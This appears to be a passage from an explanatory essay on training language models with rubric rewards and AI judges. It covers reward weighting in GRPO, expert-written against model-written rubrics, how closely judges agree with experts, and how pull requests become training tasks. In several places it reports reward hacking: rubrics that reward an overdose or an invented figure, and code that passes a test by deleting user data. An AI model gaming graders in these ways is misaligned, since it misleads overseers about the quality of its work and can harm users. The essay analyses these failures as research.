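| Keeps what the user wanted to know | 0.35 | 2 | 1 |
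| Includes the names, dates and terms that the answer depends on | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Specific enough to find the right passage | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| A single clean line | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Rubric score | | 0.875 | 0.575 |

For the first rewrite the sum is 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.875.

The final reward mixes this with a retrieval score, which a program computes from the search results:

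reward = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The retrieval score is higher when passages containing the answer appear early in the results. The team tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a, so the rubric made up at most 45% of the reward.

The rubric can strongly affect training even when its weight is small. If neither rewrite finds the answer, both retrieval scores are 0, and with a = 0.85 the rewards are 0.131 and 0.086. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of just these two the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rubric had been the whole reward. Whenever the retrieval scores tie, the rubric alone determines which rewrite GRPO reinforces. This may be one reason the three values of a gave almost the same results.

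The approach depends on the comparison between the judge and the experts, but the paper describes this step in the least detail. It doesn't report how often they agreed. The worked examples in the judge's prompt came from the same 100 pairs used for the comparison, so it is unclear how many pairs were held out.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested an AI judge on university chemistry answers that people had already marked against yes-or-no criteria. The judge matched the human marker on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. That is decent, but the judge still disagreed with the human marker on about one decision in five, even on chemistry.

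*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check that Surge AI uses for each criterion. The criterion's writer grades an answer by hand and checks whether the judge agrees, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The writer had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted.

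### Groups that teach nothing

The Vanguard team wanted a graded reward because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. If the reward is binary and the model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G attempts is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and a group of 8, this gives 0.1^8 + 0.9^8 ≈ 43%. Sampling 16 attempts would cut it to 19% but would take twice the compute. Easy questions have the same problem, since p = 0.9 also gives 43%. At p = 0.5, the chance is under 1%.

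In practice the waste was much greater. The team sampled a group of eight rewrites per question from the untrained model and applied each type of reward to the same search results. The binary reward, which recorded only whether the search found the answer, varied within just 6.5% of groups. All eight rewrites failed in about 18% of groups, which implies that all eight succeeded in roughly 75%. Most of the wasted groups therefore came from questions that were too easy, although the paper emphasises the hard ones.

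With the rubric included, rewards differed in about 44% of groups. However, the retrieval score without the rubric already achieved 41.4%, so the experts' criteria added only about three points. Their contribution shows up in the search results instead:

| Training reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in top 3 results | Answer in top 10 results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (search with the user's own question) | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
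| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Retrieval score only | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Retrieval score and rubric (a = 0.85) | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The retrieval score gave the model far more groups to learn from, but after training its searches did no better than the user's original question. Adding the rubric improved on the original question by 2.1 points in the top three and 0.6 in the top ten. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is measured against the binary reward, which had made the searches worse. That comparison also isn't quite fair, because the runs with graded rewards replaced uninformative groups with fresh ones and the binary run did not. The rubric's 2.1-point gain over the retrieval score alone is a better measure of its contribution, because both of those runs replaced uninformative groups.

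Two more results suggest that this smaller gain is real. Two AI judges that had no role in training also slightly preferred the final answers (0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1). The rubric also made training less sensitive to the details of the retrieval score. When the team trained models on the top ten results and tested them on the top three, the model trained without the rubric lost about 3 points compared with training directly on the top three, while those trained with it lost less than half a point.

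The test was small, covering one model of 1.7 billion parameters and one dataset, with a single run per setting. It used Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge queries, and a general-purpose rubric rather than a financial one. Calculating the retrieval score also requires the correct answer to each question, which a company searching its own documents often won't have. So the experiment supports the procedure, but it hardly tests whether a rubric can capture what a financial specialist knows.

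### Letting models write the criteria

The idea of training on rubrics comes mostly from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Scale AI published in July 2025. Until then people had used rubrics mainly to test models. The paper pointed out that a program checking for a correct answer is a rubric with one criterion, so a longer rubric extends the same kind of training to tasks that have no single right answer.

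GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the paper's rubrics, a separate one for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The models saw a reference answer while writing each rubric, and the paper treats that answer as a stand-in for expert guidance. A single generic list of criteria for every question worked less well. Bansal's team could use one rubric for 79,000 questions because rewriting a query is much the same task each time, whereas questions about drug doses and skin rashes need different criteria.

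Several methods from 2026 start from preference data and look for criteria that would explain why one answer was preferred. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a rubric and a second uses it to guess which of two answers the dataset marks as better. Training alternates between the two models, rewarding the one being trained when the guess is right. This produced an average gain of 4.7% on tests of reward models. The labels don't have to come from humans, since UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used to prepare the two models, contains preferences from GPT-4.

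*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the lasting standards in a "meta-rubric", a set of guidelines for writing criteria. For each pair of answers, an AI judge lists the differences, writes criteria suited to them and compares the answers on each criterion. An automatic search improves the guidelines by adding, deleting and changing rules, and keeps the versions that best predict human preferences. Those edits raised accuracy on one benchmark from 85.4% to 90.7%. Models trained with this system averaged 71.3 across five tests, compared with 68.4 for models trained with an ordinary reward model.

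*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) asks a model to explain why people preferred one image to another. It discards any explanation that doesn't lead a judge to the same preference, and merges the rest into one rubric. With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised agreement with people from 72.4% to 76.1% on a large set of image comparisons.

Rubrics can also be built without preference labels. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates five rubrics for a task and scores answers from a strong and a weak model against each. It keeps the rubric that best separates the two models, adds criteria for anything that rubric misses, and removes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one. This assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is reasonable for clinical questions but less so for fiction.

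*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) learns rubrics for writing from passages by expert writers. It cuts off a passage, has a model continue it, and looks for rubrics that score the expert's continuation as far above the model's as possible.

| Method | Where people still come in |
| --- | --- |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Reference answers, where experts wrote them |
| Xu and colleagues | Preference labels, where people supplied them |
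| Jia and colleagues | An expert's first draft of the guidelines, about 2,000 labelled pairs, and approval of changes for particular fields |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | A small number of preference labels |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Nowhere in writing the rubrics, but expert-written rubrics serve as the main test of the results |
| *Aligning Autoresearch* | Existing expert prose, and the decision about whose prose counts |

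None of these methods needs a person to write every criterion. Most still need people to indicate which work is better, but can often reuse existing judgements or writing.

### Expert-written against model-written rubrics

In the most direct comparison, *Rubrics as Rewards* trained the same small model on 3,500 health questions using different rubrics, then tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% after training with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without them. The test was also scored with physicians' rubrics, which should if anything have favoured training on physicians' rubrics. So expert input seems to have helped, but experts didn't need to write the criteria themselves, because a model could write them from an expert's answer.

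In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences and had annotators write a short rubric for each question without seeing the answers. The same AI judges then chose between the answers using either their own rubrics or the human ones.

| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
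| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Sampling up to 32 rubrics per question barely narrowed the gap between model-written and human rubrics. The Gemini 3 Flash judge reached 75.4% with just two human criteria, compared with 58% with a full rubric of its own. Across five methods, the model-written rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria.

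The benchmark overstates how much this matters for ordinary tasks, because the team deliberately kept difficult pairs, many of which had a worse answer that was longer, better formatted or more confident. The models also had no reference answers, and the strongest of them are about a year old. Still, the gap was slightly wider for GPT-5.1 (28 points) than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (27), and even Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 22, so general improvement in models was closing it slowly if at all. Hard pairs also matter for training, since a model will tend to find the confident, well-formatted answers that its grader wrongly rewards.

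Newer generators do better by using more than a model's opinion of its own rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues report that their rubrics rank answers 9% more consistently with expert rubrics than the best automatic alternative, and that training on them gives 4.5% better results on HealthBench. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in generated rubrics before training, and came first among automatic methods in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results show that generated rubrics are improving, but both methods were tested against other generators, not against experts.

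Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells expert rubrics, trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with such rubrics and raised the share of criteria it met by 15.5 percentage points. They had experts write the rubrics because they believe models miss unstated intentions. However, that gain is relative to the model before this training, so it doesn't show whether model-written criteria would have worked as well.

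### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can only reward the qualities its writers thought to include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a trained model that beat its untrained version when judges used the rubric but lost when they compared the answers without one. The rubric rewarded complete coverage and gave too little weight to precision, relevance and brevity.

Such omissions are easier to notice when rubric writers can see real answers. When Jia and colleagues wrote criteria from the question alone, accuracy on their benchmark was 86.2%, compared with 90.7% when the judge could first examine how the two answers differed. Surge's rubric writers read several model responses and restate what the user wants before writing a rubric. One user asked for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric based on the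 literal request would have rewarded beginner's vocabulary lists, which this user didn't need.

Mistakes are especially hard to anticipate. *Rubrics as Rewards* included "pitfall" criteria for errors to avoid, but removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. The paper suggests that the model writing the criteria couldn't predict which errors would matter. This is close to Foody's argument that a model can't expose its own mistakes.

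Even a complete list of criteria can fail, because adding up the points ignores how the criteria depend on one another. One of the paper's sample rubrics is for a patient with severe acidosis. The full calculated dose of sodium bicarbonate is 780 units, but the safe dose for the first four hours is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the calculation, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why to correct the acidosis only partially, and a total of 8 for showing the working, using the patient's data and interpreting the test result.

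An answer that does all of this perfectly but recommends 600 units would earn 17 of 22 points, or 77%. A brief answer that recommends 150 units and explains why would earn only 9, or 41%. Training on these scores would favour the answer with four times the recommended dose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, the calculation would earn nothing unless the dose was also safe. Somebody then has to know which criteria belong together, and experts often don't think to mention this.

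The hardest thing to write into a rubric is when to break the rules. One user in RubricBench asked for a program to convert every possible SQL database query into another format. The better answer admitted that this wasn't realistic and handled a limited set of cases. The human rubric rewarded that honesty, but the model-written one treated "all cases" as a requirement and favored an answer that falsely claimed to meet it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the evidence didn't support any definite answer, yet an invented figure scored 64 points more than an honest response under a generated rubric.

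These exceptions can be written as criteria once someone has noticed them, but in creative work there may be no general rule to add. "Avoid alliteration unless it works" still leaves the judge to decide whether the alliteration works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checklists may suit creative writing poorly. *Aligning Autoresearch* compares whole texts, which can keep examples of successful rule-breaking in the evidence, but the resulting rubric will still tend to describe what good writers usually do.

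### When the rubric needs rewriting

Rubrics greatly reduce the amount of expert grading needed for routine work. One pass through the Vanguard team's 79,000 training questions, with eight rewrites each, produces 632,000 rollouts. Experts graded about 100 pairs, or about one for every 6,320 rollouts.

The ratio is much less favourable when each task needs its own rubric. Surge's 1,000 training prompts have 10 to 40 criteria each, with a median of 19, so experts wrote around 19,000 criteria. A second expert reviewed each prompt, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

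Bansal and colleagues recommend checking the rubric again whenever the subject, the documents or the panel of experts changes. Some fields need more of this expert work than others. Jia and colleagues found that their general guidelines were already good enough where standards are mostly objective, but adding field-specific guidelines raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% on a varied set of Chinese user requests.

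Rubrics also become less informative as the model improves. The formula for uninformative groups also applies to single criteria. If the model meets a criterion half the time, eight attempts will almost always include both passes and failures. Once it meets the criterion 98% of the time, all eight attempts get the same verdict in 85% of groups, and the criterion provides almost no training signal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) therefore updates its rubric generator alongside the model at every training step. Tkachenko and colleagues try to build in "headroom", meaning criteria that some answers from stronger future models will still fail.

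*Aligning Autoresearch* repeats its search after each round of training and stops when it can no longer find a rubric that separates the model's writing from the experts'. At that point the model may have caught up, or the rubric writer may be unable to detect the remaining differences. Every round can use the same collection of expert prose, so renewing a rubric doesn't always require new human work. But when the existing examples no longer reveal what the model is doing wrong, or the model moves into a field they don't cover, someone has to supply a new standard. Experts may have to do this each time the field or the model changes, but it is a smaller job than scoring every attempt, which rubrics make unnecessary.

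## Replacing human raters with AI judges and learned taste

In rubric-based training, an AI judge already scores every rollout. People supply the comparisons and sample grades that developers use to build and check the judge. Some developers hope to do without this human work too.

The case for replacing human raters is good. Expert grading is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took 109 minutes on average to review one GDPval deliverable, or about $86 in wages. At that price, grading the 16,000 rollouts of the *Corecraft* experiment would cost about $1.4 million. Experts also agree with each other only about 70% of the time on such work, so an AI judge can be wrong fairly often and still be as useful as another expert. And in many fields, citations, published books and editors' corrections already record expert taste, so developers can train on them without asking anyone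 to score anything new.

### Comparisons made by a model

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI feedback in its best-known form in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", which asked for things like the less harmful of two replies. The model first criticised its own replies in light of these principles, rewrote them, and learned from the rewritten versions. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) came next. It works like RLHF, except that a language model makes the comparisons:

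1. The model in training writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A language model reads the prompt, both replies and one of the principles, and chooses the reply that fits the principle better.
3. Developers record how probable the language model considered each choice, and train a reward model on these probabilities.
4. The reward model scores the rollouts.

Suppose the principle is to prefer the sales report that a busy director could act on. The judge gives report A a 0.8 probability of being better than report B when A comes first, and 0.6 when A comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.7, which corrects for any bias toward one position. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model should score A higher than B by ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

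In Anthropic's experiment the AI comparisons covered only harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and of course they wrote the principles.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each about half the time. Training on AI feedback made 88% of replies harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback. These results were encouraging, but they offer little evidence about expert taste, because most literate adults can judge a summary of a Reddit post.

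### How closely judges match experts

More recent studies have tested AI judges on professional work. The judges come closest to people on narrow questions. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, compared AI and human pass-or-fail verdicts on individual rubric criteria. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared their overall scores for business tasks. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compared their ratings of conversations that test conflict resolution and project management.

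| Work judged | Measure | AI judge and human | Two humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single criteria (*MKA*) | Same verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Business tasks (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*) | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Professional deliverables (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Average agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Workplace conversations (*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*) | Cohen's kappa (0 is chance) | Similar to two humans | 0.45–0.64 |

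Medicine looks much the same: the AI panel that Borgohain and Mariathas describe matched clinicians at least as well as another clinician would.

The *MKA* judge has the highest agreement, but its errors are the easiest to identify. People rarely disagreed with each other on these criteria, so most of the 3.8% of verdicts where the judge differed from them are probably mistakes. Some may come from missing information, because the human raters had the task's input files and the judge did not. In the other studies, people disagree so much that it's hard to separate a judge's mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion.

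The business judge was also 6.4 points more lenient than people on average, which does no harm in GRPO unless the judge is more lenient towards some kinds of answer than others.

Agreement also depends on which model's work the judge is grading. GDPval's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed with experts less when grading capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Both the grader and the experts were most consistent on weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement measured on today's outputs may therefore overstate how well a judge will do once training has improved them.

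### Taste without the easy clues

A judge of professional work can often rely on objective clues, such as a wrong total or a missing section. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on writing after removing as many of these clues as possible. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, from poems to advertising copy, all written by twenty language models. The team filtered out texts that contained serious grammatical errors or factual mistakes or ignored the instructions, as well as pairs of very different lengths. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style, and a pair was included only if at least two of three annotators scored the same text higher.

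Four conventional reward models, which return a score directly, picked the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. Because of how the benchmark was built, the annotators match its labels at least 67% of the time, although that figure is inflated because it includes their own votes.

The paper also reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but only one model scored that high, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general judges either, since OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored only 48.1% in English. One model's success suggests that a judge can learn these preferences, but it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause.

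Some of the other figures also need careful reading. One of the four conventional reward models was built for mathematics, and two have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error. The worst failures come from tiny samples. Judging from the percentages, Chinese poetry had only about 11 pairs. I still trust the broad result for models of that generation, because the best of the 14 general judges reached only 68.7% in either language.

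Length is a clue to quality that reward models are especially likely to rely on. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of short stories, also found that trained reward models judged better than untrained AI judges. But when the team left out its filter for length, the reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on graphic design. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators, judging typography, colour harmony, layout and other qualities separately. The best of nine existing AI systems matched the majority of the five designers only 54.3% of the time. It had learned from over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, mostly in a photographic style, so a lot of data on a different kind of judgement didn't help much. Position also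 distorted the results. When the team swapped the two images, one AI system still chose the same position in 87% of pairs.

A small network trained on the designers' votes reached 61.1%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a human ceiling of 74.1%, but that ceiling is inflated because it compares each designer with a majority that includes the designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score about 69% on that measure.

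It is fairer to compare each designer with the other four. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%, which gives

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

The 0.3 is low because in a 3–2 split, each majority voter faces a 2–2 tie among the others, which counts as half, and each minority voter faces a 3–1 majority for the other design, which counts as zero. Leaving out ties raises the total to 64%. Either way, the network predicted the panel about as well as another designer would. The designers spent about 145 hours producing its training data, which comes to roughly $13,000 at the study's rates. Ben Huffman of Contra, who doubts that a model can have taste at all, is one of the paper's authors.

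### Learning taste from existing records

Trained readers preferred the fine-tuned models' fiction to imitations written by humans, even though the fine-tuning used no ratings. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. The median cost per author was $81, which covered training and generating 100,000 words.

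The same trained and general readers judged the results blind. On faithfulness to the author's style, trained readers had an estimated 74% chance of preferring a fine-tuned model's passage to a human writer's, and general readers had an 80% chance. With both groups pooled, the fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. Models fine-tuned on authors with more published writing were no better. Part of the improvement came from losing the usual signs of AI prose, such as clichés. A detector flagged 97% of passages as AI-written when the models were given only instructions and examples, but 3% when they were fine-tuned.

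This is strong evidence that a model can acquire a style without raters, but weaker evidence about literary judgement as a whole. The passages were short, and both the models and the human writers received a detailed description of what the original author's passage contained, so the test did not cover choosing what to write about.

Citations provide a similar record for research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, with one paper cited significantly more than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and received a reward of 1 if it was right. In the tests, it had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

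Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period, and 88.5% when predicting which of two conference submissions human reviewers had scored higher. But GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the original test without this training, and the 1.1-point gap could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 Thinking may have picked up much the same taste from its general training, or it may have memorized which papers became well known.

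Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model wrote several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, deciding by majority vote, preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the research to see whether the ideas worked. Training with a judge that had never learned from citations produced a win rate of 73.0%, so citations account for only about a quarter of the improvement over 50%.

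Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on journals' publication decisions instead. They reduced published papers to short pitches of their research question and theory, and trained the models to predict which of four prestige tiers each paper's journal belonged to. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven general AI models averaged 31.1%.

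The comparison gives the trained model an advantage, because it learned from 4,479 labelled examples of this exact task. The editors didn't have the methods and results they would normally read, and each pitch received only about three expert votes. Journal prestige is also an imperfect measure of quality. Still, the journals' record evidently contains a pattern that individual editors can't reproduce from a pitch.

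General models did far better at comparing two pitches than at sorting them into four tiers. GPT-5.2 chose the pitch from the higher-tier journal 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a model trained on journal decisions. The general models' errors in the four-tier task seem to come largely from misplacing the boundaries between tiers. Such errors matter less for reinforcement learning, because GRPO only uses how attempts compare with one another.

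A company can also try this with one person's taste. According to Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026), Dan Shipper of the media company Every is training an AI copy editor on 30,027 past suggestions by its editor in chief, Kate Lee. His earlier attempts with prompts and style guides failed because Lee's rules often conflict. For example, the same repetition can be lazy in one paragraph and essential to the rhythm of another. Shipper will consider the model successful if it catches nine out of ten edits Lee would make, she accepts nine out of ten of its suggestions, and it never introduces a serious error. In June 2026 he was still testing candidates. Lee would still have to check a candidate's suggestions to establish that it meets this standard.

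### Choosing and combining judges

A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge still has to choose which one, and the choice affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different AI judges, keeping the rubrics fixed. On HealthBench, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with known answers, scores after training ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. Some judges also led the model to write much longer answers than others did.

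Averaging two judges didn't solve the problem. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 0.296 on HealthBench and training with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338, while training on their average gave 0.307. Ignoring answers on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better. If two ratings on a five-point scale differ by more than 1.2 points, the method replaces that answer's reward with the average of the remaining answers. Its advantage becomes zero, so it has no influence on the update. Here is an invented example:

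| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average | Advantage with plain average | Advantage after dropping D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | +1.18 | +1.41 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.17 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1.52 | −1.41 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | +0.51 | 0 |

With a plain average, training would reinforce answer D because one judge rated it very highly. Dropping answers the judges disagreed on raised the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's score from 0.307 to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o mini, dropping disagreements and giving more weight to the more confident judge.

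These HealthBench gains may be less reliable than they look. The confidence intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, and the results for different thresholds are erratic. On a subset of 1,000 questions, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. On GPQA Diamond, where the team repeated each run five times, the best combination beat the best single judge by only 0.412 to 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those repeated runs give some support to the simpler finding that the choice of judge matters.

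### From predicting experts to replacing them

An AI judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other could still be a worse source of rewards. The model being trained can learn a single judge's quirks, whereas the quirks of ten experts partly cancel out over a training run.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three are instead wrong on the same 10% of cases and make their other errors independently, each can still be right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 87% of the time. Adding more judges who share those errors can't raise this above 90%. Discarding the cases on which judges disagree doesn't remove the shared errors, because the judges agree on those cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add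 that their method could discard an answer in which only one judge has noticed a safety problem.

The model in training can have the same blind spot as its judge. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, language models proposed the research ideas, rewarded them and decided whether they had improved. If language models generally overrate ideas that sound plausible but lead nowhere, nothing in that process would reveal it, though a few experienced researchers might notice it by reading the winning ideas.

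AI judges trained on past decisions can also become outdated as standards change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management journals' decisions from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers published after June 2025. Its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions. The model trained on older decisions predicted the top tier about 50% too often, apparently because journals had become more selective. Stricter standards may not hurt reinforcement learning much if the ranking stays the same, but a change in fashion can reverse the ranking. Developers can retrain on newer decisions without hiring raters, as long as people are still making those decisions.

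Novel work is harder to judge, because a model trained on past successes has little evidence about work that succeeds for a new reason. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit reviewers' documented bias towards incremental research, and Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers attract few citations at first. A model fine-tuned on a novelist's books can write another passage in that style, but the experiment didn't test whether it could recognise a good new style.

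Human judgment may not stay a stable benchmark either. In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, many of the writers who had preferred AI passages said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

The evidence supports using AI judges for routine scoring much more strongly than it supports doing without experts. An untrained judge can be nearly as good as an expert on many professional tasks, and where untrained judges failed, 145 hours of designers' time was enough to train one that worked. But that training still depended on experts, and developers need fresh expert judgements to find out when a judge has stopped working.

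Edwin Chen expects models to overtake the experts too, even though he founded a company that sells human judgement. In an interview that Every summarised in June 2026, he argued from scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with size and data) that AI will soon be able to do everything better than people can. He still expects people to supply the goal.

If Chen is right, agreement with experts will become a poor test of an AI judge. Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two experts will agree 74.5% of the time, and a perfect judge will agree with each of them 85% of the time. But a flawed judge that shares some of the experts' mistakes could also reach 85%. To tell the two judges apart, a developer needs evidence other than expert opinion, such as whether a patient recovered.

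## Why training environments miss real-world cases

Even a perfect judge can score only the situations that somebody put into training, often through small technical decisions that don't look like predictions about the real world.

### From a code change to a training task

Programming environments are the easiest to mass-produce, because open-source projects keep a public record of past work. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the main code or ask for changes. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes a pipeline that turns merged pull requests into training tasks:

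1. The pipeline takes a merged pull request that answers an issue (a bug report or a request for a feature) and separates the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the project's code to its state before the fix, inside an isolated container with the software needed to run it.
3. It writes a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. This script is the grader.
4. It validates the grader, which must return a fail on the old code with the new tests added, and a pass once the fix is in place too. If the grader gets either one wrong, an AI agent repairs the script.

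Suppose a user reports that a spreadsheet program crashes when it adds up a column containing a blank cell. The developer who fixes this also writes a test that checks whether a column with 2, a blank and 3 adds up to 5. The old code crashes on the test and the fixed code returns 5, so the test passes validation as a grader. This shows only that the test can tell the old code from one particular fix. A model's code could also return 5 by deleting every row with a blank cell, along with the user's other data in those rows. And if the test also checks the exact wording of a new warning message, which the user didn't mention, a correct fix without that wording will fail.

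### Copying an office application

Office work rarely leaves such a tidy public record, so builders have to invent more of the environment. To clone a customer database, for example, engineers rebuild the screens and buttons and fill the database with imaginary customers. Someone then writes a task, such as changing the billing contact for a company called Acme. The model reads a structured text version of each page, or a screenshot, and responds by clicking and typing. The grader then checks whether Acme's record shows the new name.

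A real company might have two records for Acme, one misspelled. The new contact might have left last month, or the account manager might expect a message before anyone touches an important client. The clone includes such details only if somebody thought to add them.

| Step | What the builder of the code task guesses | What the builder of the clone guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the material | Past changes resemble the work users will want | Which features matter |
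| Setting the starting state | Which files and tools the model needs | Which records to invent, and how messy to make them |
| Writing the instruction | The issue says what the maintainers wanted | Real users would ask in roughly this way |
| Writing the grader | The developer's tests cover what matters | Which changes to the database count as correct or harmful |
| Validating | Other good fixes will pass too | A successful trial run means the task is sound |

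Many clones have more basic problems. One AI researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that builders let an AI write the site without checking it carefully. A model trained on such a site may learn to work around bugs that the real product doesn't have. The founder of a company that builds environments said that quality control is the main bottleneck in scaling up, and that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage.

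Training environments also often leave out other people. METR, a research institute that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has listed how its own tasks differ from real work. As Witkin recounts in *Against the METR graph*, none of the tasks involved other agents, and few had limited resources or penalties for mistakes. METR also noted that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements.

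### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Some of these guesses fail because, as the Qwen Team argues, people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. The user with the blank cell wouldn't think to write "don't delete my rows", but would notice if rows were missing.

With pull requests, the maintainers may also have settled what they wanted in a conversation that was never recorded in the issue. The Qwen Team found tasks with instructions only a few words long and tasks that referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked something unrelated to the instruction, and others required the model to reproduce a typo.

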